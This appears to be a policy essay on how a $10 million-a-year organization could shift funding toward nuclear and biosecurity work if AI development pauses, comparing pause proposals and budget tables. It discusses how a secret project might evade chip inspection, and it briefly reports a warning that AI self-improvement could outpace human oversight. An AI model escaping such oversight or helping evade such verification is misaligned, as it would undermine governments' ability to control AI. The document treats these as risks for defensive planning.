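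The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt dangerous AI progress for "potentially decades". It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed, and put large groups of AI chips under inspection. Before lifting the halt, governments might require years of successful alignment research, agreement on which methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored AI project. The main text uses nuclear treaties as models and warns that AI could help people make biological weapons or upset nuclear deterrence. It has no measures against a nuclear war or an outbreak unrelated to AI, although MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists stronger critical infrastructure among the uses of the time gained by a halt.

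ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Countries would first stop developing it, then build international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states, and finally work on the science of controllable AI. ControlAI's summary of the plan has no test for ending the restrictions and doesn't mention nuclear war or pandemics.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario, known as Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI would keep improving for several years under a limit that both countries raise together, though Semafor calls the proposal a temporary pause. The countries would stop raising the limit in the mid-2030s, once AI is about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use those systems to work on alignment.

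In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says he expects the risk from AI to fall during a delay while the risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and mirror life rises. Once the two risks are equal, people have waited too long. He thinks this point is decades away, not centuries. His discussion is the clearest acknowledgement in any of these plans that waiting also carries risk, but he says it didn't make it into the scenario's main text.

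| Plan | Length of delay | Work in the meantime | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's 2023 paper | At least six months | Audits, AI agencies, liability rules, safety research | Protocols that make systems safe beyond reasonable doubt |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Until its conditions are met | Tool AI | Safety guarantees and a global dialogue |
| *A Narrow Path* | At least 20 years | International oversight, then the science of controllable AI | No test in the summary |
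| Scher and colleagues | Potentially decades | Alignment research, better governance | Proven alignment methods, misuse controls, a monitored project |
| AI Futures Project | About ten years | Joint inspection, then alignment work by very capable AI | Confidence that the AI is fully aligned |

### Three kinds of delay

An agreed pause comes with inspectors, regular meetings and probably some warning before it ends. Under MIRI's draft, members review the agreement every three years and must give 12 months' notice before leaving. An organization could plan its grants around those dates. It could also use the better relations between the United States and China to push for nuclear agreements that neither government would have considered before.

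But an agreed pause would compete with nuclear work for staff. MIRI modelled its inspections on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, so governments would probably want to hire the same few arms control veterans. MIRI's draft agreement also lets members attack facilities that are developing superintelligence, by cyber or military means, as a last resort. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the nuclear war that a multi-cause organization is trying to prevent. Nuclear specialists should therefore help design the enforcement rules before anyone signs the agreement.

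A ban without an end date makes slow projects worthwhile, such as a food reserve, a new variety of hardy crop or a doctoral program, even if they take ten years. But the ban would be difficult to maintain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI falls by two-thirds every year. Their draft requires inspection of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. If research continued at its past rate, that limit would have to drop below a single chip within three years, and to an ordinary home computer in about four or five. They would therefore restrict AI research as well as chips.

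Pandemic risk might also keep rising under such a ban. The draft allows narrow AI for scientific discovery, which could include tools for designing proteins or viruses. A biosecurity team would have to watch those tools for as long as the ban lasted.

A technical stall would not bring inspectors or new goodwill between governments. Companies would keep trying to improve AI, so progress could resume without warning, and for the first year or two nobody could be sure it had stopped. Attackers would still have the existing models, but defenders would have time to catch up, which makes biosecurity a good use of money. A stall currently looks like the least likely of the three delays, because the Future of Life Institute reported in June 2026 Anthropic's warning that AI self-improvement could soon outpace human oversight. The worst kind of stall would follow a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes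 most AI chips. Nuclear work would then be urgent immediately.

### What money can buy quickly

A funder can buy respirators and air filters within weeks, except during a pandemic, when demand is high. Software for screening DNA orders takes a few months to install. A funder can also contribute to a grant that the nuclear consortium has already reviewed.

Research takes much longer. FLI opened its nuclear research program in September 2022, and the papers on ozone loss and skin cancer came out in 2025 and 2026. A funder who started on the first day of a delay could therefore expect to wait about three years for results, even with experienced teams already in place, as FLI's program had. If those scientists had moved to other subjects, someone would first have had to train new ones.

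| Capacity | Time to build from nothing (illustrative) | Cheap way to keep it alive |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators and air filters | Weeks, in a quiet year | Small stockpile, contract with a supplier |
| DNA screening software | Months | None needed |
| Climate and crop models | Three to five years | A small grant every year to rerun and update them |
| Nuclear and biosecurity specialists | Two to five years | Permanent posts, even if only a few |
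| Trust of officials | Five years or more | The same people giving useful advice every year |

Saving a crop model's code costs almost nothing, but the code is of little use without people who know its faults, such as poor handling of frost. An organization that wants to keep a model usable should pay someone to run it once a year on a new question.

Trust is the hardest to replace because officials usually place it in individuals. An official who has had good advice from the same biosecurity researcher for six years will take her call during an outbreak, but may not take one from her successor. Specialists also lose their skills without practice, as may have happened at the big health agencies before Covid. A standby team that only writes memos could lose its skills too, so it needs real outbreaks, exercises or negotiations to work on.

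### A plan for $10 million a year

Suppose an organization spends $10 million a year, 80% of it on AI. The table shows how it might divide that money before a delay and at three points after one begins. All figures in the plan, including these, are illustrative.

| Annual spending | No delay | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI campaigning and policy | $6.5 million | $5.5 million | $2.8 million | $1.3 million |
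| Verification | $1.0 million | $1.7 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Deciding when to resume | $0.5 million | $0.8 million | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Nuclear risk | $0.9 million | $1.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Biosecurity | $0.9 million | $1.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Paid into a reserve | $0.2 million | $0 | $0.2 million | $0.5 million |
| *Share for AI* | *80%* | *80%* | *58%* | *45%* |

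Before a delay, the organization employs two nuclear and two biosecurity specialists, at $200,000 each including overheads. It gives the remaining $1 million for these causes to outside groups. The average FLI nuclear award is about $135,000 a year, so $500,000 would fund three such projects for a year, with some left over.

The organization needs to decide in advance which events count as the start of a delay, because many events will look like a delay without being one. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off worldwide because it couldn't separate users by nationality. Access returned on 1 July, according to the Future of Life Institute. The order did not stop anyone from training a new model, and an organization that had moved its money in response would have had to move it back within weeks.

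A pause in one country probably wouldn't be enough for a long delay. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They estimate a delay of a couple of years if both countries halted without wider enforcement.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One company or one country pauses | Move no money to nuclear risk or biosecurity |
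| The United States and China tell each other about large training runs | Update the list of people to hire and ask donors for pledges |
| Binding limits take effect in both countries, with inspections | Count this as the first day of a delay |
| Two generations of models from two leading companies use far more computing without clear progress | Count this as the first day of a stall |
| A war stops most production of AI chips | Go straight to the one-year budget and put nuclear work first |
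| A major country gives notice that it will leave the agreement, or strong evidence of a secret project appears | Make no new long-term grants and rebuild the AI campaign |

The event in the second row comes from MIRI's suggested path to a treaty, in which the two governments set up secure channels and notify each other of training runs before they negotiate limits. These steps would give an organization some warning, perhaps a year or more. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to start preparing verification measures with China now, so that the two countries can cooperate later if both want to.

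Three months into a delay, the organization's total spending on AI should stay the same, because the agreement would still be fragile and the campaigners who had just won it would be needed to defend it. But $1 million a year can move from campaigning to work on verification and on when to resume development. The money that had gone into the reserve can extend the contracts of outside researchers, who might otherwise take other jobs just before the organization needs them.

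After a year, spending on nuclear risk and biosecurity doubles. Good uses of the money would include a food plan for one vulnerable country, more work on how cities burn, and a trial of air filters in care homes. By the fifth year, these two causes get half the budget, some of it for posts and projects lasting at least five years. The plan splits the money equally between them because Ord's estimates support spending more on biosecurity, while the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe support spending more on nuclear work.

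The timetable depends on the type of delay. If governments agree to pause for only six months, nuclear and biosecurity budgets shouldn't change. In a stall, there is no treaty to verify, so most of the verification money should go to measuring AI progress and to biosecurity. A permanent ban would justify moving to the five-year budget after two or three years.

### The AI work that must continue

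Verification would still need money in the fifth year of a delay, because cheating gets easier over time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce a dangerous lead. That may be optimistic, because if the secret project made AI three times more efficient every year, the past rate for the whole field, its 1.5% of the chips could do as much within four years as all the chips could at the start. A small hidden team would surely make much slower progress than the whole field, but nobody knows how much slower.

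A $10 million organization can't build the inspection system. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the price of the initial hardware alone in the billions. The organization could instead pay independent engineers to look for ways to cheat, and publish a yearly estimate of how long a secret project would need. An outside estimate would be valuable because governments have reasons to hide weaknesses in a treaty they signed.

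Deciding when to resume is harder than checking a list of conditions. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China initially govern by unanimous consent, so either could block a change. Scher and colleagues also expect that leaders may have to weigh the danger of building superintelligence themselves against the danger that a secret project builds it first. An imperfect alignment method might then be good enough if the alternative were a rival building superintelligence without one.

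The people who make this decision also need to know how dangerous each further year of waiting would be. The nuclear and biosecurity teams would contribute directly to the AI work by estimating this. If they thought the yearly risk of nuclear war had tripled, the case for resuming would be stronger, and if a new vaccine system had made pandemics much less deadly, it would be safer to wait longer. CSER's method for questioning experts would suit this kind of estimate.

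Under Plan A, governments would give fully aligned AI the final say over nuclear missiles around 2040, so that it could refuse an order from someone attempting a coup. FLI opposes AI control of nuclear weapons. A multi-cause organization with that position would have to decide whether it objects permanently or only until alignment is solved, which is a question AI specialists can't answer alone.

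### What it costs if no delay comes

If five years passed without a delay, the four specialists would have cost $4 million and the outside grants $5 million, together 18% of the organization's spending. Critics could object that most of that $9 million was wasted on planning for an unlikely event.

Whether they are right depends on how much the preparation would save if a delay came. Under the plan, the organization would spend about $10 million on nuclear risk and biosecurity in the first three years of a delay. If it would waste half of this on weak projects and the wrong staff while learning the subjects without its specialists, the preparation would save $5 million. If a delay has a 10% chance of starting within the five years, the expected saving is $0.5 million, or $100,000 a year. With a 30% chance, it is $300,000 a year.

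Both sums are far below the $1.8 million a year that the plan sets aside, so the objection is correct about specialists who only wait for a delay. The full plan is justified only if at least $1.5 million a year is worth spending on the nuclear and biological dangers of the next few years, whether or not AI slows down. Donors who worry about catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions of people will probably think it is. Those who care only about extinction and accept Ord's figures should choose a much cheaper version. For $100,000 a year, a part-time specialist could keep a list of people to hire, run one exercise a year and maintain agreements with groups such as NTI.

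The calculation omits two reasons to spend somewhat more. It excludes projects that are useful only if a delay lasts long enough for them to finish, and it treats money as equally valuable at any time. A delay would probably begin during a crisis, when good advice is scarce. MIRI points out that governments often lack the will for a policy until they suddenly have it, so an organization that hadn't prepared might spend the most important months recruiting.

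### How the preparation could fail

Once a treaty halts AI development, many donors who gave out of fear of AI will think the job is done. The MacArthur Foundation's departure from nuclear work shows how much damage losing one donor can do. If the $10 million organization lost half its income a year into a delay, verification, the work on resuming and the four specialists would take $3.8 million of the remaining $5 million, leaving $1.2 million for campaigning and all outside grants. The best protection is to ask each large donor now for a written pledge of two years' support from the day a binding halt begins. Donors are more likely to agree while they are still worried.

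Money will also do little good if the staff know only AI. After the organization has spent 80% of its budget on AI for years, its managers, press officers and board members will mostly have AI backgrounds too, and they would then have to judge twice as many proposals on crops and viruses. Outside reviewers can help, as they did with FLI's nuclear grants in 2022. The organization could also have its AI policy staff spend a month each year on a nuclear or biosecurity project. Verification is a good place to start, because chip and warhead inspectors face similar problems.

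The pause could collapse. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START and New START nuclear treaties together lasted a few decades, while the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. MIRI's draft agreement leaves AI chips in existence, and Scher and colleagues admit that a country that broke the agreement might therefore build superintelligence quickly. To deal with this risk, Kokotajlo proposes letting rivals remotely disable each other's new data centres, or putting the centres in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war.

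If a delay collapsed, an organization would want to restore its AI campaign within weeks. Taking the money from its nuclear budget would usually be a mistake, because the collapse would probably come with much worse relations between the United States and China. The reserve exists for this purpose, but after five years without a delay it would hold only about $1 million, enough for roughly two months of campaigning at the old rate. The organization would therefore also need donors who had promised emergency money.

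The opposite danger is that the organization keeps defending the pause after it is no longer needed. Its income, its reputation and many of its friendships would depend on the view that AI is still too dangerous, and it could always ask for another safety test. FLI's condition of strong public support makes this easier, because the public might still oppose superintelligence long after scientists had agreed that it was safe. To guard against this, an organization could write down, before any pause begins, what evidence would lead it to support resuming. Every three years, outside experts with no stake in the pause could vote publicly on whether that evidence exists. If they voted yes and the organization still wanted the pause to continue, it would have to explain why to its donors, who should be free to withdraw their pledges.
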